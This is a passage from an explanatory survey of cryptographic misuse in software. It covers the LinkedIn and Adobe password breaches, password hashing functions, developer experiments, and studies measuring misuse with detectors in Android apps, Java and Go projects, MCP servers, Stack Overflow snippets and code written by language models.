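If the password can contain any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, the search takes about 26 hours. Two more random characters would raise that to 27 years, but people tend to choose words, names and dates, and thieves try those first.

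Researchers can construct two inputs with the same SHA-1 digest, but this weakness doesn't help a thief who needs the input behind a particular digest. A stronger general-purpose hash wouldn't solve the problem either. Nobody has broken SHA-256, but the same card tries about 27 billion SHA-256 guesses a second.

### LinkedIn and the missing salt

In June 2012 a list of SHA-1 hashes, 6,458,020 by Bitdefender's count, appeared on a password-cracking forum without usernames or email addresses. Forum members soon cracked some and noticed that an unusual number of the passwords contained variations of "linkedin" (Krebs on Security, 2016). LinkedIn reset the passwords on the list and advised its other users to change theirs.

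The 2012 LinkedIn theft was far larger than first known. In May 2016, a seller using the name "Peace" offered the email addresses and passwords of 117 million LinkedIn users for five bitcoin, then about $2,200. LinkedIn said it believed the claim, according to *LinkedIn confirms 2012 hack exposed 117M user passwords* (2016). Users who had ignored the 2012 advice to change their passwords had therefore spent four years with passwords that someone else might already know. Have I Been Pwned's *LinkedIn Data Breach* records that LinkedIn had hashed the passwords with unsalted SHA-1, and that crackers recovered the vast majority of them within days of the larger release.

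A salt is a random value that the service chooses for each user, hashes together with the password, and stores next to the hash. Like an AES-GCM nonce, it does not have to be secret, but it should differ each time so that two users with the same password have different hashes.

Without salts, a thief can hash each guess once and look for the result anywhere in the database. At 70 billion guesses a second, hashing a billion likely passwords takes about 0.014 seconds, however many users there are. With salts, the thief has to hash every guess again for every user. For 117 million users, those 1.17 × 10¹⁷ calculations would take the card about 19 days. Salts also make it useless to prepare a table of hashes before the theft.

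But a salt does almost nothing to protect a user whom the thief singles out. The salt was in the database too, so the thief can still try the billion likely passwords in 0.014 seconds, or all 2.8 trillion from the earlier example in 40 seconds. The 19 days would also shrink to one with 20 cards. LinkedIn needed a slower function as well as salts.

### Adobe and ECB mode

Adobe made a different mistake by encrypting passwords instead of hashing them. In October 2013 it disclosed that attackers had stolen customer data. According to *Analyzing the Adobe leaked passwords*, the file that later leaked contained 152,982,479 entries, each with a user's email address, encrypted password and password hint. An Adobe spokesperson quoted by Graham Cluley said the entries covered about 38 million active users with valid passwords.

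Adobe encrypted passwords with Triple DES (3DES), using the same key for every account. A service does not need to decrypt passwords, and being able to is dangerous because anyone who obtains the key can read all of them at once. Duo points out that some Adobe employees could presumably have read them.

In this case nobody needed the key, because Adobe had used the cipher in electronic codebook (ECB) mode. ECB, the simplest mode of operation and one that researchers still often find in app code, cuts a message into blocks and encrypts each one separately under the same key, with no nonce or initialization vector. The same plaintext block therefore always gives the same ciphertext block. Triple DES has eight-byte blocks, so a short password fits into one block, and two longer passwords that begin with the same eight characters have the same first ciphertext block.

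The hints were not encrypted at all. In the following invented example, each letter stands for one block of ciphertext:

| Account | Encrypted password | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | "numbers" |
| 2 | P | "one to six" |
| 3 | P | (none) |
| 4 | Q R | "the usual, with a 1" |
| 5 | Q S | "the word password, then 2" |

The second hint suggests that P is the encryption of "123456", and the first hint is consistent with that. This also reveals the password of account 3, although its owner left no hint. The last hint suggests that Q is the encryption of "password", so the password of account 4 is probably "password1".

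The real file was often easier to read. azuki.vip's *Passwords, user models, and Adobe’s mistake* notes that many users wrote hints such as "pwd is 123456", and that decoding the most common ciphertext exposed more than two million accounts. Scott Helme found that the most common hint, "dog", appeared 559,216 times. bit-tech's *Adobe data breach far worse than first claimed* reports that the web comic xkcd compared the file to a giant crossword puzzle.

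This attack depended on popular passwords and careless hints. Unlike LinkedIn's thief, a thief without Adobe's key could not test guesses by calculation. As long as the key stayed secret, an Adobe customer with an unusual password and an unhelpful hint was therefore better protected than a LinkedIn user with the same password.

Adobe said the stolen data came from a backup system it had planned to shut down. Its main system had used salted SHA-256 for more than a year, according to a news story reposted by Atheistic Press (2013). The better method did not help customers whose passwords were still in the backup system.

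The damage could also spread to other companies, because a criminal could have tried the recovered Adobe passwords on other sites' login pages, such as Facebook's. A member of Facebook's security team, commenting on Krebs on Security (2013), confirmed that Facebook had used Adobe passwords that researchers had already recovered to look for its own users who had the same ones. Facebook could do this without storing readable passwords by running each recovered password through its own hashing process and comparing the results.

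### A function that is slow on purpose

Password hashing functions take a salt and slow down every guess. The older ones, such as PBKDF2 and bcrypt, repeat a calculation many times. The graphics card in the Hashcat thread made 70 billion guesses a second against SHA-1 but only about 255,000 against bcrypt at 32 repetitions. At 1,024 repetitions, that would fall to about 8,000.

Argon2, which won the international Password Hashing Competition in 2015, also requires a lot of memory. It fills that memory with values derived from the password and the salt, each depending on earlier ones, and may pass over it several times before producing the hash. An attacker who discards values to save memory has to recalculate them. Graphics cards are good at cracking passwords because they can make thousands of guesses in parallel, but those guesses all have to share the card's memory. If each guess needs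 46 MiB (about 48 million bytes), a card with 32 GB has room for only about 700 at a time.

PentesterLab's *Security Glossary* lists two settings from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, for the recommended variant, Argon2id. One uses 46 MiB of memory and a single pass, and the other uses 19 MiB and two passes. A post in the forum thread *Argon2 KDF Support* traces these figures to Steve Thomas, whose *Minimum Password Settings* (2022) derives them from the speed of a graphics card's memory. The aim is to hold an attacker to about 10,000 guesses a second per card. With m bytes of memory and t passes, Thomas's formula assumes that each guess moves (3t − 1)·m bytes to or from memory:

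- 46 MiB and one pass: 2 × 46 = 92 MiB per guess
- 19 MiB and two passes: 5 × 19 = 95 MiB per guess

The card Thomas used for reference could move 960 GB a second, or about 92 MiB for each of 10,000 guesses.

At that rate, the search that took 40 seconds with SHA-1 would take about nine years. Newer cards have faster memory, so the settings have to be raised over time. The settings also can't protect a very common password, since an attacker could try the million most popular ones against a single user in 100 seconds. The *Argon2 KDF Support* post recommends a limit below 1,000 guesses a second if the password also encrypts data.

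NIST's current guideline, SP 800-63B-4, requires a salt and a suitable password hashing scheme but does not name one, according to *Argon2id*.

### What developers do unless someone asks

Bcrypt dates from 1999, so developers have long had a better option for storing passwords than SHA-1 or Triple DES. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of why they don't use it, in which 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn each had a day in the laboratory to write the registration code for a social network in Java. The researchers asked half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, which has a ready-made password hashing function, while the rest had to build their own or find a library.

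None of the ten students who were not asked to consider security protected the passwords at all. Seven of the ten who were asked stored some kind of hash, but only four followed good practice. One of the other three used MD5, which is even faster than SHA-1, without a salt.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the experiment to 40 students, including 18 of the original 20. None of the 20 students without the instruction stored passwords securely, compared with 12 of the 20 who received it. Two of the uninstructed students had tried to protect the passwords but gave up. Eight said they had not known that hashing and salting mattered, while others said they had put working code first or that security was not part of the task.

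Lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle, since in a pilot for the first study, some students who had not been told to store passwords securely went back and added secure storage when they reached a survey question about it. All 12 successful students in the larger study had copied their password code from the web, and nine of them scored six out of seven on the researchers' security scale. One who lost half a point had followed a 2013 tutorial that used 1,000 iterations of PBKDF2. That still met NIST's published minimum, although a draft of its next guideline raised the figure to 10,000.

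Students in a laboratory know that no real user will suffer from their mistakes. Of the 28 who stored passwords insecurely, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). They posed as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photos and hired 43 freelancers for €100 or €200 each. In their first submissions, four of the 22 freelancers without a security instruction hashed the passwords, as did 13 of the 21 with one. The uninstructed freelancers did slightly better than the uninstructed students, but the difference could easily be chance.

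The researchers then asked the 18 freelancers who had delivered plain-text storage to store the passwords securely, and 12 of them added a hash. This brought the total to 29 of 43, but the count includes any hash, however weak. The final submissions break down as follows:

| Final method | Freelancers |
|---|---|
| bcrypt or PBKDF2 with a random salt | 11 |
| Another hash, or a poorly chosen salt | 4 |
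| MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256 without a salt | 14 |
| Reversible encryption | 6 |
| Base64 | 8 |

Fourteen freelancers thus repeated LinkedIn's mistake years after the theft. Six encrypted the passwords, as Adobe had, three of them with Triple DES, and nearly all of the six built the key from the website's name. One freelancer chose Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key, so that "the clear password is not visible". Another called the job "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 within ten minutes. Many used "encryption" and "hashing" as synonyms, and one who said he had used a hashing algorithm had encrypted the passwords.

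These samples are small, and freelancers from one website may not resemble developers at a large company. But asking for secure storage made a difference again when Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were in a study. They found secure storage in 5 of 21 submissions without the instruction and 15 of 22 with it.

Many developers store passwords insecurely even when asked to pay attention to security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to all their participants, mostly freelancers. Among those who wrote working code without AI, 40.4 percent failed to store passwords securely, about twice the share among those who used Google's Gemini.

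## How common misuse is and how well it can be counted

Experiments with a few dozen developers help explain why misuse happens, but they can't measure how much of it reaches released software. Researchers have tried to measure that by classifying published vulnerabilities and by scanning thousands of apps at a time with misuse detectors, programs that search code for patterns of cryptographic misuse.

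### Published vulnerabilities

*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) covers the 337 vulnerabilities from January 2011 to May 2014 that a public database had labelled "Cryptographic Issues". It excludes 68 from its analysis, mostly flaws that could crash a program without weakening its cryptography. Cryptographic libraries contained 46 (17 percent) of the remaining 269, and applications contained 223 (83 percent). The most common application errors included inadequate certificate checks (42), weak ciphers (35) and keys written into the code (25).

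Lazar and colleagues attribute 223 of 269 vulnerabilities, or 83 percent, to applications misusing cryptographic libraries. In 79 of those 223 cases, however, the developer had sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it at all, which is a serious mistake but not misuse of a primitive. Without those cases, applications account for 144 of 190 vulnerabilities, or 76 percent.

These are shares of reports, so they don't measure harm. A certificate-checking flaw in the GnuTLS library lasted more than ten years and affected hundreds of software packages, but it counts once, the same as a fixed key in an app that hardly anyone uses.

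### Six rules and 11,748 Android apps

A detector can examine software in which nobody has reported misuse. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) built one called CryptoLint, described in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. It searches compiled apps for calls to cryptographic functions and traces each call's arguments back through variables, stored fields and other methods to the source of their values. If an encryption key depends only on constants in the code, anyone who downloads the app can extract it.

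The researchers downloaded 145,095 apps from Google Play in mid-2012. They ignored 11 common libraries to avoid counting the same code repeatedly, and found 15,134 apps that used Java's cryptographic functions outside those libraries. CryptoLint finished analyzing 11,748 of them but ran out of time or memory on the rest. Of the 11,748, 10,327 (88 percent) violated at least one of six rules.

| Rule | Apps in violation | Share of 11,748 |
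|---|---|---|
| Do not encrypt in ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Do not use a constant encryption key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Do not use a constant IV in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Do not use fewer than 1,000 iterations to turn a password into a key | 1,636 | 14% |
| Do not start the random-number generator from a constant | 1,629 | 14% |
| Do not use a constant salt to turn a password into a key | 1,574 | 13% |

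More apps violated exactly two rules (5,759) than exactly one (3,838).

Egele and colleagues examined some apps by hand, including a game with at least 50 million installations. The game encrypted data with DES, an obsolete cipher, in ECB mode under a constant key, then sent it over plain HTTP. CryptoLint had found the key, so the researchers could easily decrypt the traffic they recorded.

They also followed an open-source password manager through two years of changes. Its developer began with AES in ECB mode and put two random bytes in front of each password, which disguised repeated passwords only in the first 16-byte block. The developer then switched to CBC mode but used a constant IV, so two copies of the same password still had a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the same ciphertext. A later version chose the IV at random, but with a generator not meant for cryptography. The developer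 was clearly trying to improve the app's security, and each version was better than the last, but all of them violated a usage condition.

The six rules covered only a small part of misuse. CryptoLint could detect a constant IV but not a changing one that an attacker could predict, and it could not analyse cryptography in an app's native code (code compiled directly for the processor). None of the rules concerned certificates, repeated AES-GCM nonces or usage limits.

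### What Java did with "AES"

ECB ranks first in the table largely because of a default setting. A Java developer requests a cipher with a string such as "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding", which names the cipher, the mode and the method for filling up the last block. Only the cipher's name is required. If the developer wrote just "AES", both Java and Android defaulted to ECB, and the documentation for this function did not mention the default.

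Of the 7,656 apps that used ECB, 5,656 got it by default and 2,000 specified it explicitly. The difference was larger among calls for AES alone, where 4,803 named no mode and 818 specified ECB.

The default explains only part of the result. The ECB rule was the only one that 3,033 apps violated, so if nobody had used ECB, 62 percent of the apps would still have violated at least one rule.

### Misuse inside libraries

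An app's developer may not have written the code that a detector flags. Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov (2018), in *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications*, applied the same six rules with a new detector, BinSight. It also identified where each call came from by comparing the code's package name with a list of libraries that the researchers had compiled largely by hand.

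In a random sample from 2016, 92.4 percent of the 95,775 apps that used cryptography violated a rule. But libraries made about 91 percent of the cryptographic calls and were the only source of violations in 89.5 percent of the flagged apps (79,207). Muslukhov and colleagues also reanalysed 10,222 of the apps from Egele's study. They found 249 libraries besides the 11 that Egele and colleagues had ignored, and concluded that about 70 percent of the flagged apps had violations only in library code.

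A faulty library exposes an app's users just as much as faulty code written by the app's own developer. But the most common violation in 2016 was harmless. It came from Google's library for its Play services, which used a constant key and a constant IV to disguise part of its own code, not to protect anyone's data. The key had to be in the app for the code to run. Muslukhov and colleagues call this a "functional" false positive, because the code breaks the rule without creating a weakness. Correcting this library would have cleared 50,015 apps, reducing the share of flagged apps from 92.4 percent to about 40 percent.

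The same library complicates the comparison between 2012 and 2016:

| Violation | Share of relevant calls, 2012 | Share of relevant calls, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 53% | 29% |
| Constant IV in CBC mode | 31% | 71% |
| Constant key | 45% | 57% |
| Constant starting value for random numbers | 69% | 43% |

A warning that Google added to its programming tools after Egele's study may have contributed to the fall in ECB use. The increases were in violations of the two rules that the Google Play library breaks. That library was absent from the 2012 sample, so it may account for much of the change. In code written for a single app, the share of CBC calls with a constant IV fell.

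### Apache projects and running apps

Rahaman and colleagues (2019) tested their detector, CryptoGuard, on 46 large open-source Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation and found misuse in 39. They checked the 1,295 warnings by hand and judged 1,277 of them, or 98.6 percent, to be correct. A correct warning meant that the code matched a pattern of misuse, which doesn't establish that someone could attack the project.

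Piccolboni and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring the danger with CRYLOGGER, which runs an app and records the values passed to cryptographic functions instead of analysing the app's code. Code that never runs therefore cannot trigger a warning. The researchers ran 1,780 popular Android apps, then reverse-engineered 28 by hand and found that 14 were vulnerable to attack. This is good evidence that misuse often matters in practice, but 28 apps are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they had been a random sample of flagged apps, the true share of flagged apps that are vulnerable could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

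### Warnings that developers reject

In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) examined what makes a warning worth acting on. They collected 936 open-source Java projects developed mainly by companies' employees. Only 210 used the cryptographic functions under study. They ran CogniCrypt, a detector that reports any departure from descriptions of permitted uses, and it flagged 185 of the 210, or 88 percent. It produced 2,695 warnings, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of 157.

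They could not judge 31 of these warnings, usually because the warning was too unclear or pointed to the wrong place. They confirmed 93 of the other 126, or 74 percent. Many of the false alarms came from errors in CogniCrypt's rules. One rule misspelled OAEP, a padding method for RSA encryption, as "OEAP", so CogniCrypt flagged code that used it correctly.

Some of the confirmed warnings were of little use to a developer. Twenty-two concerned secrets stored in Java strings, which a program cannot erase from memory on demand. An attacker would already need access to the running program to read them, and developers sometimes receive passwords as strings from other software and have no easy alternative. In other cases, a program used the weak hash function MD5 for a purpose unrelated to security, such as checking whether an array of numbers had changed during a calculation. Thirteen warnings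 concerned deliberate mistakes in the test files of a code-analysis program.

Wickert and colleagues rated 43 percent of the warnings as high severity. They based each rating on the type of misuse, not on a successful attack. They rated every insecure hash function as high severity, even though the manual review had found that some programs used one harmlessly.

The researchers reported 55 confirmed warnings to the projects and heard back about 22. One project fixed the problem. In 15 cases the developers saw no need to act, for example because the code only generated test data or because they considered it secure in its setting. The other six were unresolved.

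Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors in *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses* (2022) and found that none was best in every respect. They then sent 57 reports to the developers of Apache projects, who rejected 30 and accepted nine. The developers doubted that the detectors were reliable, that the suggested fixes were right, or that anyone could exploit the flaws.

Developers who misuse a primitive may not understand the attack, as the interviews about certificate checks showed, so their rejection of a warning does not prove that the flagged code is safe. But the low rate of fixes suggests that many warnings give developers too little reason to change working code.

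### Misuse that detectors miss

Detectors also miss real misuse, sometimes because the code is only slightly unusual. In *From base cases to backdoors* (2025), Olaiya and Nadkarni collected 140,431 calls that either requested a cipher or defined a certificate check. The calls came from 20,508 Android apps, most of which control smart-home and other connected devices. They read 5,704 of the calls by hand, choosing some from every level of complexity so that the sample would include rare forms.

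They found 96 ways of writing these calls. One app requested a cipher by the number 1.2.840.113549.3.2, which stands for the weak cipher RC2. Another assembled its request from the fragments "AES", "/EC", "B/PKCS7P" and "adding", so "ECB" never appeared in the code. The oddest started with "AES/GCM/NoPadding", which specifies a secure mode, then changed GCM to ECB by moving the G back two places in the alphabet and the M back eleven.

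Olaiya and Nadkarni found at least 858 calls of this last type. They regard it as an attempt to deceive automated detectors and human reviewers, which would make it deliberate misuse. No one can tell from the code alone who wrote it or why. With so many calls, some are probably copies of code that several apps share.

They then tested 23 of the simplest patterns on six popular detectors. At least one detector fully recognised five of the patterns, and some partly recognised another six. None could handle the remaining 12, which accounted for 12,876 of the 59,002 calls that the test represented, or about 22 percent. CogniCrypt warned that it could not analyse four of the 12, but the other detectors gave no such warning. Not all the missed calls were misuse, because the same pattern can be used to request a secure or an insecure cipher. The researchers did not test whether attackers could exploit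 the misuse they found.

Vulnerability databases also have gaps. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, August 2026) audits the labels that the US National Vulnerability Database uses to classify flaws. The researchers built an AI system that reads a flaw's description, the vulnerable code and the fix, and then chooses a label. It chose the right label in 85 of 100 test cases.

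One study applied a labeling system to 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026. The system's choice matched the official label in 49.7 percent of cases, and most of the mismatches were defensible alternatives or mistakes by the system. The evidence contradicted the official label in 3.6 percent of cases. For the 157 vulnerabilities in the cryptographic category, the labels matched in 32.5 percent of cases and the evidence contradicted the official label in 2.5 percent.

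The low error rate for that category is only partly reassuring, because Nong and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities by their official labels, and the 157 leave out cryptographic flaws filed under other labels. For example, the database listed a 2026 flaw in a program that could repeat AES-GCM nonces as "Exposure of Sensitive Information", which describes a consequence of the mistake. Anyone searching for nonce reuse by label would miss it. Lazar and colleagues also chose their 269 cases by label, so they could have missed flaws in the same way, though the audit does not cover the years they studied.

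### Go software and servers for AI models

Most of this research concerns Java, but much of the software that runs cloud services is written in Go. Go's standard library offers fewer algorithm choices and safer defaults, so its users' mistakes may be more likely to involve configuration. For example, Go's SSH package disables outdated ciphers, but the developers of the messaging system NATS turned them back on.

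In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, Andersson and Monperrus (2026) ran four detectors on 328 well-maintained projects whose main purpose depends on cryptography. The detectors produced 7,473 findings, about 23 per project. Andersson and Monperrus call these misuses, but they had no independent list of the real misuses in the projects, so the total is better understood as a count of warnings.

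A project's total also depends on which detectors its developers run. The four detectors together cover 14 types of misuse. GitHub's CodeQL covers only five of them, but it is the only detector that looks for JSON Web Tokens with unchecked signatures. The 14 types do not include exceeding a usage limit or resetting a nonce counter while a key is still in use. Both would be hard to detect from code alone, because they depend on how long a program runs and what happens to it.

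In December 2025, Yan, Zhang and colleagues published *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, a study of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. These programs give AI models a standard way to use outside tools such as databases. The protocol does not encrypt or authenticate messages, so some developers add their own cryptography. Yan and colleagues scanned 9,403 servers and found cryptographic code in 720. Their detector reported misuse in 19.7 percent of those (about 142), including access keys for AI services written into the code, tools that encrypted with DES in ECB mode, and login tokens based on MD5.

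Some of the risk comes from how models use these servers. A server might offer one function that shortens a password to the length of a key and another that encrypts a file with whatever key it receives. If a user asks the model to encrypt a file with a password, the model may call the first function and then the second, producing weak encryption even though neither function calls the other in the code. Yan and colleagues designed their detector to look for such combinations. Its warnings about them show that a model could combine the functions badly, not that one has done so.

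The 19.7 percent is far below the 88 percent for Android apps and Java projects, but the detectors, programming languages and rules all differed, so the gap does not show that MCP developers are more careful.

### From flagged programs to exploitable ones

The headline percentages leave out programs that do not use cryptography, or that use it only in ways the researchers chose to ignore. Including every program the researchers collected gives a very different picture:

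| Study | Programs collected | Programs flagged | Share of analysed programs with cryptography | Share of all programs collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egele and colleagues, Android apps | 145,095 | 10,327 | 88% | 7% |
| Muslukhov and colleagues, 2016 Android apps | 115,683 | about 88,500 | 92% | 76% |
| Wickert and colleagues, Java projects | 936 | 185 | 88% | 20% |
| Yan and colleagues, MCP servers | 9,403 | about 142 | 20% | 1.5% |

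The two Android studies have similar headline figures, but the shares of all apps they found misusing cryptography differ by a factor of about ten. This is partly because Egele and colleagues left out apps whose only cryptography was in the 11 common libraries, and partly because CryptoLint could not finish analyzing every app. Someone who wants to know how often developers get cryptography wrong needs the share among programs that use it, but an app store operator may care more about the share of all apps.

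The two columns also don't give the share of programs that an attacker could exploit, because the same violation can be disastrous in one program and harmless in another. The game that Egele and colleagues examined and an old version of Google's advertising library both encrypted data under a constant key. The game sent the result over plain HTTP, so an eavesdropper with the key could read it. Egele and colleagues also criticised the library for sending users' locations encrypted this way, but Muslukhov and colleagues found that it sent them over HTTPS, which protected them from eavesdroppers even if the inner encryption was useless.

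Misuse is widespread by all of these measures. It appeared in phone apps, company-backed Java projects and new AI tools, and hand checks confirmed many of the warnings. It is much less certain how much of this misuse attackers could exploit. The best large-scale comparison of flagged and attackable apps comes from the certificate checks described earlier, where the share of Google Play apps that a code search flagged was more than ten times the share that a later test could attack.

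## Insecure code from forums and language models

When thousands of apps contain the same mistake, many of their developers may have got it from the same source. Some of the developers with faulty certificate checks had copied them from a forum. Copying can also spread good practice. In the larger Bonn experiment, all 12 students who stored passwords securely had taken their code from the web. For years the usual source was Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and readers vote on the answers. Many developers now ask a language model instead.

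### How a snippet reaches an app

A developer who searches for the error message that a self-signed test certificate causes may find a thread with code like this:

```
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
```

Java calls this method to check a server's certificate, and the method should raise an error if the certificate is bad. This version is empty and never raises an error, so pasting it in makes the developer's error message disappear but also makes the app accept every certificate.

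In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues tried to measure how often such code ends up in apps. They searched nearly two million Android questions and answers and found 3,834 different snippets that called security functions. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled a snippet insecure only if it had a clear fault, such as a constant key, ECB mode or an empty certificate check. Snippets that were merely outdated, or that left the dangerous choice to the developer, were labelled secure. Even so, they judged 420 of the 1,360 insecure.

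The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, on these labels and applied it to all 3,834 snippets. It marked 1,161 (30 percent) as insecure. In the best of five tests, 65 of the 72 snippets it marked were insecure, and it missed 19 other insecure snippets.

App stores distribute compiled code, so the researchers could not search it for a snippet's text. Instead, they translated the snippets and apps into a common form and compared how data moved through each method. A match required nearly the same data flow, all the snippet's constants and all the security functions the snippet called. This comparison would still detect a copy with renamed variables but would miss one with a changed constant.

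Of 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play, 200,672 (15.4 percent) contained at least one matching security snippet, and 97.9 percent of those contained an insecure one. Most of the apps with insecure snippets, 180,388 of them, contained the same one, an empty certificate check like the one above. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4 percent of all the apps. Among these, the most common snippet for encrypting data used AES in ECB mode and appeared in 18,000 apps.

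The empty check is also the weakest evidence of copying. It has no instructions to compare, so the researchers identified it by its method names, which Java requires. A programming editor can generate the same empty methods. Of the apps, 198,347 matched code from a question, and people who ask questions usually post code they already have. Some of that code may have been copied from an app to the forum, or to both from another source.

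Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove where the code came from, but they point out that insecure snippets found in more apps also had more views. Among snippets posted in questions, the quarter found in the most apps averaged 2,792 views, compared with 1,373 for the quarter found in the fewest. This fits with copying, but a common problem would also attract more readers and lead more developers to write similar code independently.

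Readers had posted warnings about the most common insecure snippet, and in general, snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than those without. This is probably because popular code attracts both warnings and copying, but the warnings did not stop the code from spreading. Votes were also a poor guide to security, since insecure answers with a warning scored 15.5 on average, compared with 6.2 for those without.

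### Working code and secure code

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in 2016, that tested more directly whether the source affects the code. The participants were 54 Android developers, most of them students, who each had four tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth could use anything.

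In the only task that involved cryptography, participants had to switch a connection from HTTP to HTTPS even though the server's certificate contained the wrong name. The other tasks concerned stored logins, access by other apps and unnecessary permissions, so the results are about security in general. The researchers checked beforehand that every source contained a secure solution to each task.

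| Source | Working solutions | Secure working solutions | Share of working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |

The Stack Overflow group completed 67 percent of its tasks, compared with 40 percent for the official documentation group. Both groups produced 18 secure solutions, so the difference came entirely from code that worked but was insecure. The Stack Overflow group produced 17 such solutions and the documentation group produced three. Insecure code that works is worse for users than no solution, because a developer is much more likely to release it.

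Restricting developers to official documentation would not be realistic. Participants who used it could often explain what a secure solution needed but couldn't implement it. At work, they would probably look elsewhere. Participants who were free to choose their sources read the documentation first, then often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Participants given books did well on both measures, but only one person in the free-choice group opened one.

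Some participants knew they were copying dangerous code. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. Others may have had no warning. Of the 41 relevant threads that participants visited, 20 contained ready-to-use code. In ten of those 20, all of the code was insecure, and only three of the ten discussed the consequences. The 14 professionals completed slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their solutions were no more secure.

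### Changing what developers find

If developers copy whatever works, one remedy is to make secure code just as easy to find. *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes a modified version of Stack Overflow that used a neural network to recognise insecure cryptographic code. The site attached a warning to this code that explained the danger and recommended safer examples. An ordinary comment can also warn readers, but it often doesn't give them working code to use instead. For 99.37 percent of the insecure examples, Stack Overflow already had a similar one with strong cryptography. In a user study, the advice significantly helped developers with common Android encryption tasks.

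In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) tried a less visible approach by modifying a search engine to rank pages with secure code higher. Developers who used it submitted code that was significantly more secure and also more likely to work. Developers can therefore finish a task without accepting less secure code if the first example they find is both secure and usable.

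### Misuse in code from language models

Language models learn to program partly from public code, so they can learn its mistakes. A moderator can correct a faulty forum snippet for all later readers by editing one post, but a model writes new code for each request, so there is no single answer to correct.

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 12 Java tasks. Nine covered basic cryptography, such as encrypting data, signing a message or deriving a key from a password. The other three covered secure connections, including checks of a server's name and certificate. They worded each task three ways and asked each model for 30 programs per wording, or 1,080 in total.

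A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the required library functions. CryptoGuard, the detector tested earlier on Apache projects, then checked the valid programs for misuse. One researcher also reviewed every valid program by hand before seeing CryptoGuard's results, then re-examined any disagreements.

The review found misuse in 58.5 percent of Llama's 973 valid programs and 36.6 percent of GPT-5.5's 1,019. In an earlier study of the same tasks, about 70 percent of ChatGPT's programs contained misuse.

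Llama's failures were heavily concentrated. On six of the 12 tasks, every valid program contained misuse:

- encrypting data with a shared key
- computing an authentication tag
- deriving a key from a password
- opening a TLS connection
- checking the server's name
- checking its certificate

Neither model made a detectable mistake in public-key encryption or digital signatures. GPT-5.5 also made none with random numbers, but it often failed at deriving keys, storing keys and opening TLS connections. Lu and colleagues think the hardest tasks were those with requirements missing from the request. For example, a request to derive a key from a password may not specify the salt or the number of iterations. The students who stored passwords insecurely unless asked to store them securely had made a similar omission.

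The test may have overstated the problem by counting hard-coded sample passwords and keys as misuse, since a developer might replace them before release. Its instructions called for a complete program with a main function to test the code, which encourages models to include such values.

Another 2026 study, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang's *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, shows how much the result depends on what counts as a flaw. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for 240 programs that used AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 compiled, often because the models called functions that don't exist. The researchers' own detector flagged 32 of the 56 (57 percent).

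All 32 programs stopped abruptly if a cryptographic operation failed, so an attacker might be able to crash a server by sending it a damaged ciphertext. This fault doesn't expose the message or the key. Only two programs violated a usage condition that protects secrets. One had a key written into its code, and the other created a random nonce and used it for two encryptions. Rust's compiler can check that a nonce has the right length but not whether the program has used it before.

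The prompt for the program that repeated its nonce first asked the model to name the scheme's most important security requirement. The model could therefore have correctly stated that nonces must not repeat and still written code that repeated one.

Two failures in 56 programs is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which tends to produce nearly the same program from the same prompt. Ten attempts at each of 24 combinations of model, algorithm and prompt therefore provide much less evidence than 240 independent programs would.

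The highest rates of flawed code come from *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 150 Python tasks. Each task had three versions, one encouraging an insecure shortcut, one neutral and one asking for specific good practices. The share of programs with at least one flaw ranged from 56.0 percent for the small model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 70.0 percent.

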